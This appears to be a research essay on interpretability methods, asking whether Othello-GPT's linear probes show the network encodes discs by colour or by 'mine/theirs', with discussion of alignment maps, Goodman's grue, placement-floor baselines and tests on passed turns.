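One possible way around the problem is to change the activations and observe the output, instead of only reading the activations. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables and looks for an alignment map, an invertible function that transforms the activations so that each variable has its own set of coordinates. The researcher then replaces one variable's coordinates with their values from another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, that is evidence for the algorithm. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

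In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that this test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it, given four other assumptions. The most important is that no layer loses information about the input. The others are that the possible inputs are countable, that some setting of each layer can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

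Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". They got nearly perfect accuracy with nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, but with linear maps they came close to perfect alignment only on the fully trained model.

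Colour and side are a simple example of the problem. If you know whose turn it is, you can compute either one from the other. With nonlinear maps, an algorithm that tracks colours and one that tracks sides would therefore align equally well with Othello-GPT. Distinguishing them requires a restriction such as linearity.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards restricting alignment maps to linear ones, because the success of linear maps tracked the network's own performance during training, but they say they cannot make this intuition formal. They also found that their nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used new names, so testing on different kinds of input may catch some of the empty alignments. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that critics have called linear maps both too permissive and too restrictive. *Parasite Features* (2026) adds to the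 first criticism by showing that some linear alignment maps combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for.

Interventions still leave the choice of label to the researcher, who chooses the algorithm's variables just as they choose a probe's target.

### A ladder of labels

If either the label or the readout can be complex, we should count the complexity of both. To assess the side label this way, I compare it with labels that involve more freedom and labels that involve less. I count the freedom in bits, or yes-or-no choices, starting from the colour label.

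| Label | Free choices beyond colour | What a linear success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | none | each square has a direction for colour that stays the same on both turns |
| Colour times one turn sign, shared by all squares (side) | 1 bit | each square has such a direction, and all of them reverse when the turn changes |
| Colour times a free sign for each square and move number | 64 × 59 = 3,776 bits | each square has such a direction, which may reverse at any move, in a different pattern for each square |
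| A label read off the activations | no fixed limit | nothing |

Specifying the side label takes only one bit because the rules of the game already determine whose turn it is, and the only choice is whether to multiply by that sign. Someone who did not know the rule and had to list a sign for each move number would need 59 bits. The total stays low because all the squares share the sign, so a researcher could not change it for one square that fits poorly without changing it for the other 63. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* stores the side labels as a matrix of −1, 0 and 1, and its update after each move begins by negating the whole matrix.

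Lower rows of the table allow more kinds of network to pass. With the free signs, a researcher could get a linear result from a network that reversed its code for one corner every third move and for another corner every fifth. But even this label is not empty. If the researcher fixed the signs on some games and the probe then worked on others, the result would still show that the network has a linear code for each square at each move number, though this is a weaker finding than the side label would give.

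Counting bits this way also fixes the problem in the Alice and Bob example. The arbitrary tags did so well because Alice could choose what to send. If she must instead always send the colours of the discs, and may use any other label only as an intermediate step, the bits needed to convert that label back into colours count towards her total.

- If she uses a linear colour probe, it is little better than guessing on the discs, so she needs almost one bit per disc. An average position has 34 discs, which makes about 34 bits.
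- If she uses a linear side probe that is right on 99.5% of squares, correcting its errors costs about 3 bits per position. Bob then needs the turn sign to convert sides into colours. That costs one more bit per position, or nothing if he can work it out from the move number.
- If she uses a label with its own free sign for each disc in each position, Bob may be able to read the label perfectly. But he then needs 34 signs to recover the colours, so she has saved nothing.
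- If she uses "blue", Bob reads it without error and still knows next to nothing about the colours.

These figures are rough and don't count the probe itself, but the differences are large. Switching to the side label saves about 30 bits per position and adds at most one. Most of the information about who owns which disc therefore has to come from the activations. If Alice had to supply a separate sign for every disc, the objection would be completely right.

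A probe needs few extra weights to read colours instead of mine and theirs. In *MetaOthello* (2026), which trains transformers on several variants of the game, the usual linear readout has 64 separate classifiers, each mapping 512 numbers to 3 possible answers, for a total of 98,304 weights. The same readout could give colours if it had one more direction to read the turn, with 512 more weights, and multiplied each square's result by the turn. It would no longer be linear, but it would be only about 0.5% larger. Describing the two readouts as "linear" and "nonlinear" therefore makes the relabelling look more important than it is in the joint account.

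(The comparison with 98,304 weights also shows why we shouldn't read too much into the total number of bits. A table of 3,776 signs is small beside the readout, and Alice would recover its cost within about two games if it made a linear probe work. What matters is how many other networks the same label would have let through.)

### What a short rule leaves open

The side label follows a short rule, so Nanda is unlikely to have found a lucky label by searching. Even if he had tried a thousand rules of similar length, he would have had only about 10 bits of choice. Nanda and colleagues tested the linear side probe on 1,000 new games, which contain around two million discs if we count every position. Choosing among a thousand fixed rules could not produce near-perfect accuracy on that many discs by luck.

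Hazineh and colleagues trained a separate network and got almost the same accuracies with this label. Premise 3 is false for that network, because Nanda had chosen the label after looking at a different network, so the new network's activations could not have influenced the choice.

A label with a short rule can still require a lot of computation, because bits measure how many choices the researcher made, not how much the label computes. "The player who wins if both sides play perfectly" takes only a few words, but working it out from an early position requires an enormous search. The exclusive or in the side label is tiny by comparison, yet it is the one step that a linear probe cannot perform. One bit of choice was therefore enough to make a failing linear probe succeed, but we can't infer from the rule's length whether the network ever needs to compute the exclusive or itself. A short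 rule can also define a target that is easy to predict. "Who placed this disc" is just as short, and it can be worked out without tracking captures.

Even a short definition of a label can leave the result empty. Othello-GPT's training games came from a program that plays random legal moves. In principle, someone could write down that program, the training procedure and the random seeds, and add "run all this and check whether the 200th number after layer 5 is above zero". This complete definition of "blue" might fit on a few pages, which is much shorter than a list of the network's 25 million weights, but it is no more meaningful. To exclude it, we have to require that the rule be short when stated in terms of the game, without mentioning the network.

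Even then, the count depends on which terms we start with. I counted one extra bit for side because I started from colour, and if I had started from side, I would have counted the extra bit for colour.

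## Whether colour or side is the derived variable

The charge that Nanda did part of the work in advance assumes that colour is given and side is derived from it. That is true of the labels, which Nanda derived from a board of black and white discs. But Othello-GPT never receives that board, so to find out whether side is also derived for the network, we have to start from the input it does receive.

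### What the move list contains

Each token names a square and nothing else. Suppose a player put a disc on some square at move s, and the network is now predicting move t. If nobody has passed, the disc's original colour depends on s alone:

black if s is odd, white if s is even

Its original side depends on how far apart the two moves are:

mine if t − s is even, theirs if t − s is odd

For example, suppose black placed a disc at move 7. When the network predicts move 12, the difference between the move numbers is 5, which is odd, so the disc's original colour counts as "theirs". When it predicts move 13, the difference is 6, which is even, so the same colour counts as "mine".

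Neither label is in the input, so the network has to compute both. Colour is slightly easier at this stage because it depends on one move number instead of two. Colour is also a little easier for the four central discs, because their starting colours are constants that the network can learn once, while their starting sides alternate with t.

The difference looks small compared with the work of tracking captures. Let r be the number of the last move that placed or captured the disc. With r in place of s, the same two rules give the disc's current owner, so it is black if r is odd and "mine" if t − r is even. The central starting discs have no r until they are captured. Finding r can require most of the game's history, and that work is the same for both labels.

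Another apparent advantage of colour is that a move changes the colours of only the captured discs. With side labels, the captured discs keep their labels and all the others switch. For example, a white disc that black is about to capture is "theirs". After the capture the disc is black and white is to move, so it is still "theirs". Anyone who keeps a single board and updates it after every move would find colour much more convenient.

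Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take as many layers as a game has moves, up to 60, and the network has 8. It can still copy partial results from earlier positions in the move list. It would have to reverse a side copied from an odd number of moves back, but it could use a copied colour unchanged. This is a reason to expect the network to use colour, but a weaker one than it would be for a person replaying the game.

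It is also unclear what "black" could mean to a network whose only input is a list of squares. Hazineh and colleagues state in their appendix that white always moves first, while Cao and colleagues give the first move to black. If one also swaps the colours of the starting discs, the two versions of the game produce exactly the same lists of moves, and no network could tell them apart. In terms of the list, a disc is "black" if the player who moved first was the last to place or capture it, and "mine" if the player who moves next was the last to do so. Both definitions identify a player by a particular move, and neither uses the other label.

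Colour is therefore basic in the researchers' labels but not in the network's input, which somewhat weakens the objection. Nanda did add an exclusive or to the old label, but the 2022 researchers may already have put one between the network and its target by asking for colours. The move list alone doesn't settle whose target is separated from the network's variable by an exclusive or.

### Grue and bleen

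Philosophers have argued for decades about "grue" and "bleen", two words that relate to each other exactly as these labels do. Nelson Goodman introduced "grue" in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as grue if somebody examines it before a fixed future date T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. "Bleen" has the same definition with the colours swapped.

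Every emerald examined so far is green and, since T is still in the future, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined after T. Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is the problem of explaining why we may project "green" and not "grue".

An obvious reply is that "grue" is an artificial word, because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's answer was that this depends on where one starts. For someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", it is "green" that needs a date in its definition. The side labels have the same structure:

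| Goodman's words | Othello labels |
|---|---|
| grue: green if examined before T, otherwise blue | mine: black if black is to move, otherwise white |
| bleen: blue if examined before T, otherwise green | theirs: white if black is to move, otherwise black |
| green: grue if examined before T, otherwise bleen | black: mine if black is to move, otherwise theirs |
| blue: bleen if examined before T, otherwise grue | white: theirs if black is to move, otherwise mine |

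The table's comparison of grue with probe labels seems to be new, and it has limits. The closest published discussion is Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which connects Goodman's riddle to deep learning but not to a researcher's choice of probe target.

One disc can be "mine" at one move and "theirs" at the next, so "mine" differs in one respect from the original "grue". Chow, who has collected Goodman's exact wordings, stresses that an emerald need not change colour to be grue. The grue emeralds that are green just happen to be the ones people examine before time T. "Mine" is closer to another version that Goodman acknowledged, in which the word applies to an object at a particular time.

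A more important difference is the evidence available. Goodman's gemologist has seen only emeralds from before T, so no observation can separate the two hypotheses until T arrives. In Othello the turn switches at almost every move, and researchers can collect as many positions as they like from both sides of the switch. Only a probe trained on positions with the same player to move is in the gemologist's situation, because researchers can't distinguish "black" from "mine" until they test it on positions with the other player to move.

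So grue doesn't show that the choice between colour and side is arbitrary. It does show that one can't dismiss "mine" just because its definition mentions whose turn it is, since the definition of "black" in terms of "mine" mentions it too. Mentioning a time isn't a defect anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* gives the example of occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which refers to a particular time but can still appear in good hypotheses in cosmology.

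### Natural for whom?

Philosophers have offered several reasons to prefer "green" to "grue". They come out differently when the vocabulary belongs to a network.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have projected many more hypotheses with "green" than with "grue", and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched words. Among people, colour is probably the better entrenched way to describe an Othello board. Hazineh and colleagues say most humans would picture it in black and white, which would explain why the first probes targeted colour. Othello-GPT doesn't share that history, and the closest thing it has is its training, in which gradient descent repeatedly adjusted the weights to improve predictions. If entrenchment means anything for a network, the entrenched variable is the one its trained weights read, which can only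 be found by examining the network.

Buckner notes that Goodman's answer also leaves open whether our vocabulary is a historical accident. One could raise the same doubt about a single trained network. But Hazineh and colleagues' separate network also has the side code, so the accident would have had to happen twice, though the two networks have very similar designs and training.

W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that our sense of which things belong together is reliable because creatures that grouped things badly made bad predictions and left fewer descendants. Training could play a similar role for a network. However, it selects for correct predictions of legal moves, and a network that stored each disc's colour and whose turn it was could make those predictions too. Training would favour storing side only if that made the task easier to learn or reduced the computation it needed.

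Quine's reply also offers little support for colour. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises the possibility that human concepts are social conventions rather than natural kinds, which are groupings that exist independently of us. The colours of Othello discs are clearly a convention, since the game would be the same in red and yellow.

The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. On his view, the properties of fundamental physics are the most natural, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in those terms. For a wooden Othello set, colour is more natural than side, because the paint on a disc is easier to describe physically than whose turn it is. But Othello-GPT was trained on games generated by a program, which had no painted discs. If we take the moves as basic, the definitions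 of colour and side are about the same length. If we take the network's activations as basic, side is more natural than colour, but "blue" from the previous section is the most natural label, because its definition mentions only one number in the residual stream.

This last result is a serious problem for any attempt to define natural labels by their distance from the activations. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) argues that a solution to the riddle must do more than deal with "grue". Likewise, a criterion that counts "mine" as natural is of little use if it also counts "blue" as natural.

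*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists several theories that predict networks will converge on the same concepts, including the natural abstractions hypothesis and philosophical accounts of natural kinds. From these theories, one would expect Othello-GPT to track who owns each disc, but it's less clear that they could predict whether it uses colour or side. A theory that identifies concepts by the information they carry would treat colour together with the turn as the same thing as side together with the turn.

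Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", the world's behaviour becomes more cumbersome to describe, and that analysing language alone will not explain why. This argument is more useful here because Othello has written rules, so we can state them in both vocabularies and see which version is longer.

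### What the rules require

Take any position, turn every disc over, and let the other player move. The legal squares stay the same. In symbols, let L(c, p) be the set of legal squares when the board has colours c and the turn sign is p. Then

L(c, p) = L(−c, −p)

If black is to move, p = 1 and the side board m is the same as c. If white is to move, p = −1 and m = −c, so the symmetry turns L(c, −1) into L(m, 1). In both cases

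L(c, p) = L(m, 1)

The right-hand side contains only m, so the side board alone determines the legal moves, and the network never needs information about which player is black. The side board and the chosen square also determine which discs flip. In chess the symmetry is less simple, because the two players' pawns move in opposite directions.

The rule for a legal move needs only one version if it is written in terms of sides. The square must be empty, and in some direction from it there must be an unbroken line of one or more "theirs" discs followed by a "mine" disc. Writing the rule in terms of colours takes two versions, one for black's turns and one for white's.

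Neuron 1393, which Nanda examined, shows how this could matter inside the network. To describe it by colour, he needed one rule for odd moves (D1 white and E2 black) and the reverse for even moves. To describe it by side, he needed only one rule: C0 empty, D1 theirs and E2 mine. These squares lie on a diagonal, so this is the condition for capturing the disc on D1 by moving to C0.

A single neuron can detect that pattern from side codes with a weighted sum and a cut-off. It can't do so from colour codes and the turn sign. Suppose C0 is empty. The neuron would have to fire in two opposite cases:

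- D1 white, E2 black, black to move
- D1 black, E2 white, white to move

All three signs differ between these cases, so the neuron's weighted sums are b + k and b − k, where b is its constant term and k is the inputs' contribution in the first case. The neuron fires in both cases only if both sums are positive, so b must be positive. The other six combinations of signs form three opposite pairs, and the two sums in each pair also average b. At least one sum in each pair is therefore positive, so the neuron would fire wrongly in at least three of the six, and detecting the pattern exactly takes two neurons.

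The board has 960 such patterns, counting every combination of an empty square, a direction and a number of trapped discs, and excluding the central squares, which are never empty. A network that worked entirely in colours would need 1,920. That probably exaggerates the difference, since a network need not have a separate neuron for each pattern. A colour-based network could also convert the 64 colours to sides before applying the rule, which would take much less capacity than doubling the number of patterns, but it would then represent the board by side.

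Hazineh and colleagues make this argument briefly, calling side the "more natural" choice because the rules require only knowing which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. Nanda also notes that black's legal moves become white's when every disc changes colour, and mentions that Haoxing Du made the same observation when analysing networks that play Go.

The saving comes from the rules of Othello, so there is a reason to call side natural besides the fact that a linear probe can read it. One could have worked this out before training any network, but nobody seems to have done so for Othello-GPT. Nanda introduces the point with "in hindsight", both alone and with colleagues, so the argument explains a result that was already known rather than predicting it.

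### Useful but perhaps not used

The symmetry shows that a side board would be useful to a network that predicts legal moves, but not that Othello-GPT uses one. The network could store side codes and predict moves in some other way, or it could combine the side codes with the turn and apply two colour rules, even if that would be wasteful.

Hazineh and colleagues found a case in which a network encoded information useful for predicting moves but did not use it. They trained several smaller networks on more than 20 million games, and the smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the side board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of larger ones. But when they changed the board encoded in a one-layer network's activations, its predictions did not change to match. In a network with four layers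 and one head, the same kind of edit worked much as it had in the full-sized network.

The failure in the one-layer network is not very surprising. The probe reads the board after the only layer, when all that remains is the final weighted sum that scores the moves. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, which a weighted sum of the side codes can't compute, so the network can no longer apply the rule to the board. The same reasoning applies to the end of a deep network. Probes read side almost perfectly from the last two layers of Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer network, but edits there had no visible effect on the next move.

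A side board can therefore have a high probe score and a good argument from the rules in its favour and still do nothing at that layer. The one-layer network has a linear side code but doesn't use it to choose moves, so the simplicity of the single rule can't be the only reason such codes appear. To show that a network uses its side code, one has to find out what its later parts read.

### Distance and its square

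Researchers who accept the same probe results still disagree about what they mean. Nanda thinks he found the better variable. He argues that the network has to predict moves for both players, so side is "far more natural from its perspective". The point can be made without giving the network a perspective, since the correct output is the same function of the side board on every turn. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's variables may differ from the ones people expect. This assumes that some variables belong to the model and that researchers can be wrong about them.

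The 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues is more cautious. It warns against projecting human preconceptions onto a network, and then suggests that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". Its example comes from physics. In Newton's law, the gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²

Suppose a network computes this force, and one of its neurons has the value r². We could describe that same neuron as a nonlinear representation of the distance or as a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity the law uses.

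The Newton example came from Wattenberg, who had expected the board representation to be nonlinear. The mine and theirs result supports Olah's opposite prediction, that there was a linear representation underneath. In Nanda's account, Olah didn't specify the underlying variables, so the prediction's success is evidence that the network has a linear code, but not that side is the natural name for what it encodes. The Newton example raises the question of whether a representation can be linear or nonlinear before someone has chosen what it represents.

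However, the choice between colour and side makes a much larger difference to what a linear probe can find than the choice between r and r² in the example. For positive distances, r and r² determine each other without any further information, and over a limited range their relation is nearly a straight line. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2 units, a weighted sum of r² and a constant accounts for over 99% of the variance in r, so a researcher who chose the "wrong" target would hardly notice. A side code alone, by contrast, gives no information about colour when turns and sides are balanced.

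The example also suggests that which description is more useful depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron, not on the observer. If the network uses the neuron only to compute gravitational force, the rest of its computation needs r². If another part of the network computes how long a journey takes, that part needs r. Nanda and colleagues seem to allow for this in a footnote, where they say that encoding mine and theirs is perfectly sensible for the model because Othello is symmetric.

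A deflationary view rejects even that much. It holds that side is just another description of the same activations as colour with a direction that reverses with the turn, so once we know how accurate each probe is and what each edit changes, no question remains about which variable the network "really" represents.

The deflationary view is right about those two descriptions, but the choice of label is still not a matter of taste, because a network with a fixed colour direction would have different activations. There is also a fact about whether later layers respond to the side code in the same way on both turns. If they do, changing only the turn component should not affect the predicted moves. If they first convert sides back into colours and then apply the rule for a player identified without that component, the same intervention should produce wrong moves. A deflationist can accept this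 and still refuse to call either variable natural. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "natural", but evidence that the later layers work in colours would count against Nanda's claim about Othello-GPT.

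## Decoding tests: placement floors, transfer between turns, and passed turns

The researcher computes the side label by multiplying each disc's colour by the turn sign, so a linear probe doesn't have to do that multiplication. Measuring how well the label can be predicted without the network helps show how much of the probe's success this explains. A disc often still belongs to the player who placed it, so predictions that use every move but ignore captures will be right about many discs. The best accuracy such predictions can reach is the placement floor. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the activations reflect captures only if it exceeds this floor.

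### Measuring the floor

Garg measures how far a probe gets from the floor towards a ceiling, the best accuracy anyone could reach from the full input:

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe scores 0 if it matches the floor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than the simple facts used for the floor. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the list of moves determines the board.

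Garg ran the released Othello-GPT on 1,000 new random games, picked eight random positions from each, and tried to predict all 64 squares at each position, which gave 512,000 examples. Garg split the examples by game, using 60% of the games for training, 20% for choosing layers and classifiers, and 20% for testing.

For the floor, Garg trained linear classifiers, small neural networks and boosted decision trees on three summaries of the moves. None of them involves working out a capture, and each includes everything in the one before:

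- *Position* consists of the move number and the location of the square.
- *Recency* adds whether one of the last four moves was on this square, which player made it, and how far the square is from the latest move.
- *Placement* adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, how many moves ago, and whether it was the player now to move or the opponent.

The placement summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed hands. The results were as follows:

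| | Colour label | Side label |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor from recency | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor from placement | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Nonlinear probe | 0.892 | 0.985 |
| U of linear probe, above placement floor | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| U of nonlinear probe, above placement floor | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The position floor matches the 61.8% baseline that Nanda and colleagues used in 2023. The placement floor is almost 20 points higher, so the older baseline made every probe look better than it should have.

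Even so, the linear side probe closes 92% of the gap between the placement floor and perfect accuracy. The probe and the placement summary differ more on occupied squares alone, since both find most of the empty ones. The placement summary gives the right owner for 65% of discs. The linear side probe is wrong on 1.4% of all squares, and 54% of squares are occupied, so even if all its mistakes were on discs, it would be right on at least 97% of them.

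The linear colour probe does worse than the placement summary. Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for the probe's accuracy. But that accuracy matches the earlier estimate for a probe that finds the empty squares and guesses the colours of the discs, which suggests that the linear probe recovers even less than placement. The nonlinear colour probe, trained on the same network, recovers 45% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about captures, and the negative score comes from using a linear probe to decode colour.

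The choice of floor matters much more for colour than for side. The linear colour probe's U is 0.33 above the position floor, 0.24 above the recency floor and negative above the third. The linear side probe's U is 0.96, 0.96 and 0.92 above the same three floors.

### Why the turn sign cannot supply the captures

Suppose that a disc started with colour a, which is +1 for black and −1 for white, and that players have captured it k times since. Every capture reverses its colour, so

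c = a·(−1)ᵏ

and multiplying by the turn sign gives

m = a·p·(−1)ᵏ

The researcher's factor p is the same for every square and doesn't depend on k. Working out who owns a disc still requires knowing whether k is even or odd, and the turn sign doesn't help with that.

It follows that the best possible floor is the same for both labels whenever the summary reveals whose turn it is. Let O stand for the summary. The best possible accuracy for a label T is the average, over positions, of the probability of its most likely value given O:

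floor = E[maxₓ P(T = x | O)]

If O determines p, then P(m = x | O) = P(c = x·p | O). The three probabilities for side are therefore the same as those for colour, possibly in a different order, so their maximum is the same. Garg's summaries include the move number, which determines whose turn it is unless a player has passed, so the measured placement floors of 0.80 and 0.81 are about as close as expected.

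This equality can fail for linear classifiers, because they can't multiply by p. Garg repeated the whole comparison with linear classifiers and got placement floors of 0.762 for colour and 0.803 for side. The placement summary records the player who placed a disc relative to the player to move, so it already contains the exclusive or needed for the side label. If it had recorded that player as black or white, colour would probably have the higher linear floor.

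The linear results directly estimate what relabelling contributes. Switching from colour to side raises linear accuracy by about 4 points when the classifier reads the placement summary, and by about 24 points when it reads the activations. The researcher does the same multiplication in both cases, so the much larger gain must come from information in the activations that the placement summary lacks.

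Garg also gave linear probes the placement summary and the activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 for side, but barely changed it for colour, from 0.768 to 0.767. A linear colour probe gains nothing from the activations beyond what placement provides, although the same activations let a linear side probe recover nearly all of the captures.

These results refute the objection that the label supplied most of the information about who owns each disc. A narrower objection remains, that the researcher computed the exclusive or and the network may never do so.

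### How high could the floor go?

The probe scores and the floors in Garg's comparison are both probably too low, since more training data would probably raise the scores and a richer summary would raise the floors. For example, one could approximate captures by guessing that a disc has changed hands if the opponent has recently played several moves along the same line, without checking that the line is unbroken. Garg points out that approximating captures would raise the floor and lower U.

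The floor would have to be much higher to change the conclusion about side. With a floor of 0.90, the linear side probe would still recover 86% of the remaining room, and with a floor of 0.95, 72%. To bring U down to zero, a summary would have to predict 98.6% of squares. It would then be replaying most captures correctly, so it would no longer be a fair example of what one can predict without them.

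The average hides large differences between squares. Nobody can capture a disc in a corner, because no line of squares continues past it on both sides, so it always belongs to the player who placed it. The placement summary therefore determines the corners perfectly, and a perfect side probe there would be no evidence that the network tracks captures. Discs near the centre can change hands many times, so a probe's success there is stronger evidence of this. Calculating a separate floor for each square would show these differences.

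A floor also can't show whether the label itself was a reasonable choice. The label "blue", defined by the sign of one arbitrary number in the residual stream, gets a perfect U. A linear probe predicts it with accuracy 1, so

U = (1 − floor) / (1 − floor) = 1

for any floor below 1. Garg's test rules out one way for a probe result to be empty, which is that the target was easy to predict from simpler facts.

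### From black's turns to white's

Training a side probe on all positions requires multiplying the colour labels by the turn sign. One can avoid this step by training only on positions where black is to move, with the original colour labels. The probe is then tested on positions where white is to move.

Neuroscientists call this kind of test cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi and colleagues used it in 2020 on recordings of neurons in monkeys, training a decoder under some conditions and testing it under others. If the decoder still works, the brain area represents the variable in a similar way in both sets of conditions, because a decoder trained on one code would fail on an unrelated one.

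For Othello-GPT, the possible codes lead to very different predictions:

| What the network stores | Direction for black on white's turns | Discs right without changes | Discs right after exchanging "black" and "white" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | reversed | almost none | almost all |
| Colour | the same | almost all | almost none |
| Both, equally strongly | perpendicular | about half | about half |

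Nanda ran this test in both directions with two probes, one trained on odd moves, when black is to play, and one on even moves. He trained them on four million games, which he says was far more than he needed, and tested them on 5,000 mid-game positions from 100 games. The probe for black's turns worked fairly well on white's turns once he swapped its outputs, though less well at the corners. The probe for white's turns also transferred to black's turns this way, and the two probes had learned directions that were nearly negations of each other.

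This agrees with the first row of the table. It is also harder to attribute to relabelling than the pooled result, because neither probe was trained on labels multiplied by the turn sign. Nanda swapped the outputs only at test time, and he applied the same swap to the whole board. If the network had stored half of the squares by colour and half by side, the swap would have corrected the predictions for one half and made them wrong for the other.

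The angle between the two directions contains more information than the transfer accuracy. Write v₊ and v₋ for a square's colour directions on black's and white's turns, as before, and suppose that they are equally long. If the side part of the code is v and the colour part is w, the cosine of the angle between v₊ and v₋ is

(|w|² − |v|²) / (|w|² + |v|²)

A pure side code gives a cosine of −1 and a pure colour code gives +1. A cosine of −0.9 could be called "nearly negated", but the colour part would still have about 5% of the squared length of the side part. A colour component this small would barely affect transfer, but a later layer could still read it. The exchange test can therefore show that side dominates the code, but not that colour is absent.

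Angles read from probe weights can be misleading, though, because a probe's direction for one square also depends on what the network stores about other squares. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained linear probes on a separate eight-layer network and found that the directions for neighbouring squares were more alike than those for distant ones. Some of this similarity may come from the probes rather than the network, since neighbouring discs are correlated and a probe will use any correlation that improves its predictions.

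The weaker transfer at the corners has at least two possible explanations. Corners are often empty in the middle of a game, so the probes had fewer examples of discs there. Corner discs also never change colour, so a network could store their colours directly with little disadvantage, which would spoil the transfer. Comparing the transferred probe at the corners with a probe trained on white's own turns could distinguish these explanations. If both were weak, the shortage of examples would be the better explanation. If only the transferred probe were weak, the network would probably be using a different code there.

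The probes also transfer between layers. Nanda's layer 6 probes worked very well after layer 4, but less well after layers 3 and 7. Baldwin's layer 6 probe did as well on the activations of earlier layers as the probes trained on those layers. So the network seems to keep roughly the same directions through much of its computation, which makes it less likely that each probe found its own arbitrary way to extract the board.

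However, Nanda separated his positions by whether the move number was odd or even, and he had removed all games with passes. Without passes, black makes every odd-numbered move and white every even-numbered one. His results therefore show that the code reverses at every move, but not whether it follows the player or the move number.

### When a player passes

Let q be the parity sign, which is +1 when the next move is odd-numbered and −1 when it is even-numbered. Until someone passes, q equals the turn sign p. After the first pass, q = −p until the second pass.

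"Mine" can then mean either c·p, which depends on the player to move, or c·q, which depends on the move number. The two labels are identical in games without passes and opposite on every disc after a single pass. After that pass, a probe that is almost always right by one label must be almost always wrong by the other, so these positions allow a much sharper test than ordinary ones.

The network has to infer passes only if its input doesn't mark them, and published descriptions of the input are confusing. Nanda and Baldwin both describe one of the 61 tokens as a token for passing. Cao and colleagues also call token 0 a pass token, but it never appears in their 990,623 games. When a player passes in these games, the other colour moves twice in a row. Cao and colleagues determine whose turn it is by replaying each game with Li and colleagues' board code, rather than from the move number. Garg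 also says that the input does not mark passes. Token 0 probably fills the unused places when a game ends before move 60.

The network's predictions support this reading. Garg found that its top choice was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions (99.94%), and in 98.67% of positions after a pass. If the network had learned from games that marked passes, an unmarked pass would look like ordinary alternation, and the network would predict moves for the wrong player. Some squares are legal for both players, but far too few for 98.67% of those predictions to be legal.

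The error rate after a pass is still about 23 times the overall rate. That may overstate the difficulty of passes because they happen mostly towards the end of games, as Baldwin notes. A fairer comparison would use equally late positions from games without passes. The 98.67% may also be based on few positions. The network made only 34 mistakes in total, so there were at most about 2,600 positions after a pass, and there could have been as few as 75, with one mistake among them.

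So the network takes passes into account by the time it chooses a move, but we can't infer from this which label its board code follows. The network could reverse the side code whenever a pass disturbs the usual turn order, or the code could follow the move number and later layers could swap "mine" and "theirs" when needed.

### Which label the probes used

Some published probes set their labels by move number, and others by the player to move. Nanda's alternating signs and the odd-timestep rule in his 2023 paper with Lee and Wattenberg both follow the move number. *othello gpt 0* (2025), a replication on a smaller board, also reverses the signs of every second position. Baldwin labels squares by the player to move, as do Cao and colleagues, and Garg describes the side label in the same way. Baldwin explains that passes make this labelling "more subtle than just switching every other state".

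Nobody seems to have scored one probe against both labels on positions after a pass. Overall accuracies are only weak evidence, since these positions are a small part of the data. For example, the linear probe of Cao and colleagues, which uses labels based on the player to move, gets 99.37% of squares right on games that include passes. If the network's code followed the move number, this probe would be wrong on nearly every disc where the two labels disagree. Discs cover roughly four fifths of the board late in the game, so the probe could then have reached 99.37% only if the labels disagreed in no more than about 0.8% of positions.

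One could therefore make a first check without running the network, by counting how often p and q differ in the games Cao and colleagues used. If they differ in clearly more than 1% of positions, a code that follows the move number cannot explain the accuracy. Garg's numbers imply only that at most about 4% of positions in a different sample came after a pass, so they do not settle whether p and q differ often enough to rule out such a code.

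A similar problem affects Baldwin's evidence that the network represents the turn. Baldwin trained linear probes to predict which colour would move next, and they quickly reached more than 99% accuracy. This supports the earlier assumption that the turn has its own direction in the activations. But guessing from move parity is also right wherever p and q agree, so the accuracy of that guess is the floor for this target. If p and q disagree in fewer than 1% of positions, the floor is itself above 99%. Showing that the network represents the player to move would require reporting the probe's accuracy on the positions where parity gives the wrong answer.

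### An experiment on passed turns

A proper test of the board code would train a linear side probe only on positions before any pass, where the two labels are the same and the training data can't favour either. It would then run the probe on positions after exactly one pass and score its answers on discs against both labels. Testing the probe on equally late positions from games without passes would show how much accuracy it loses simply because the game is nearly over.

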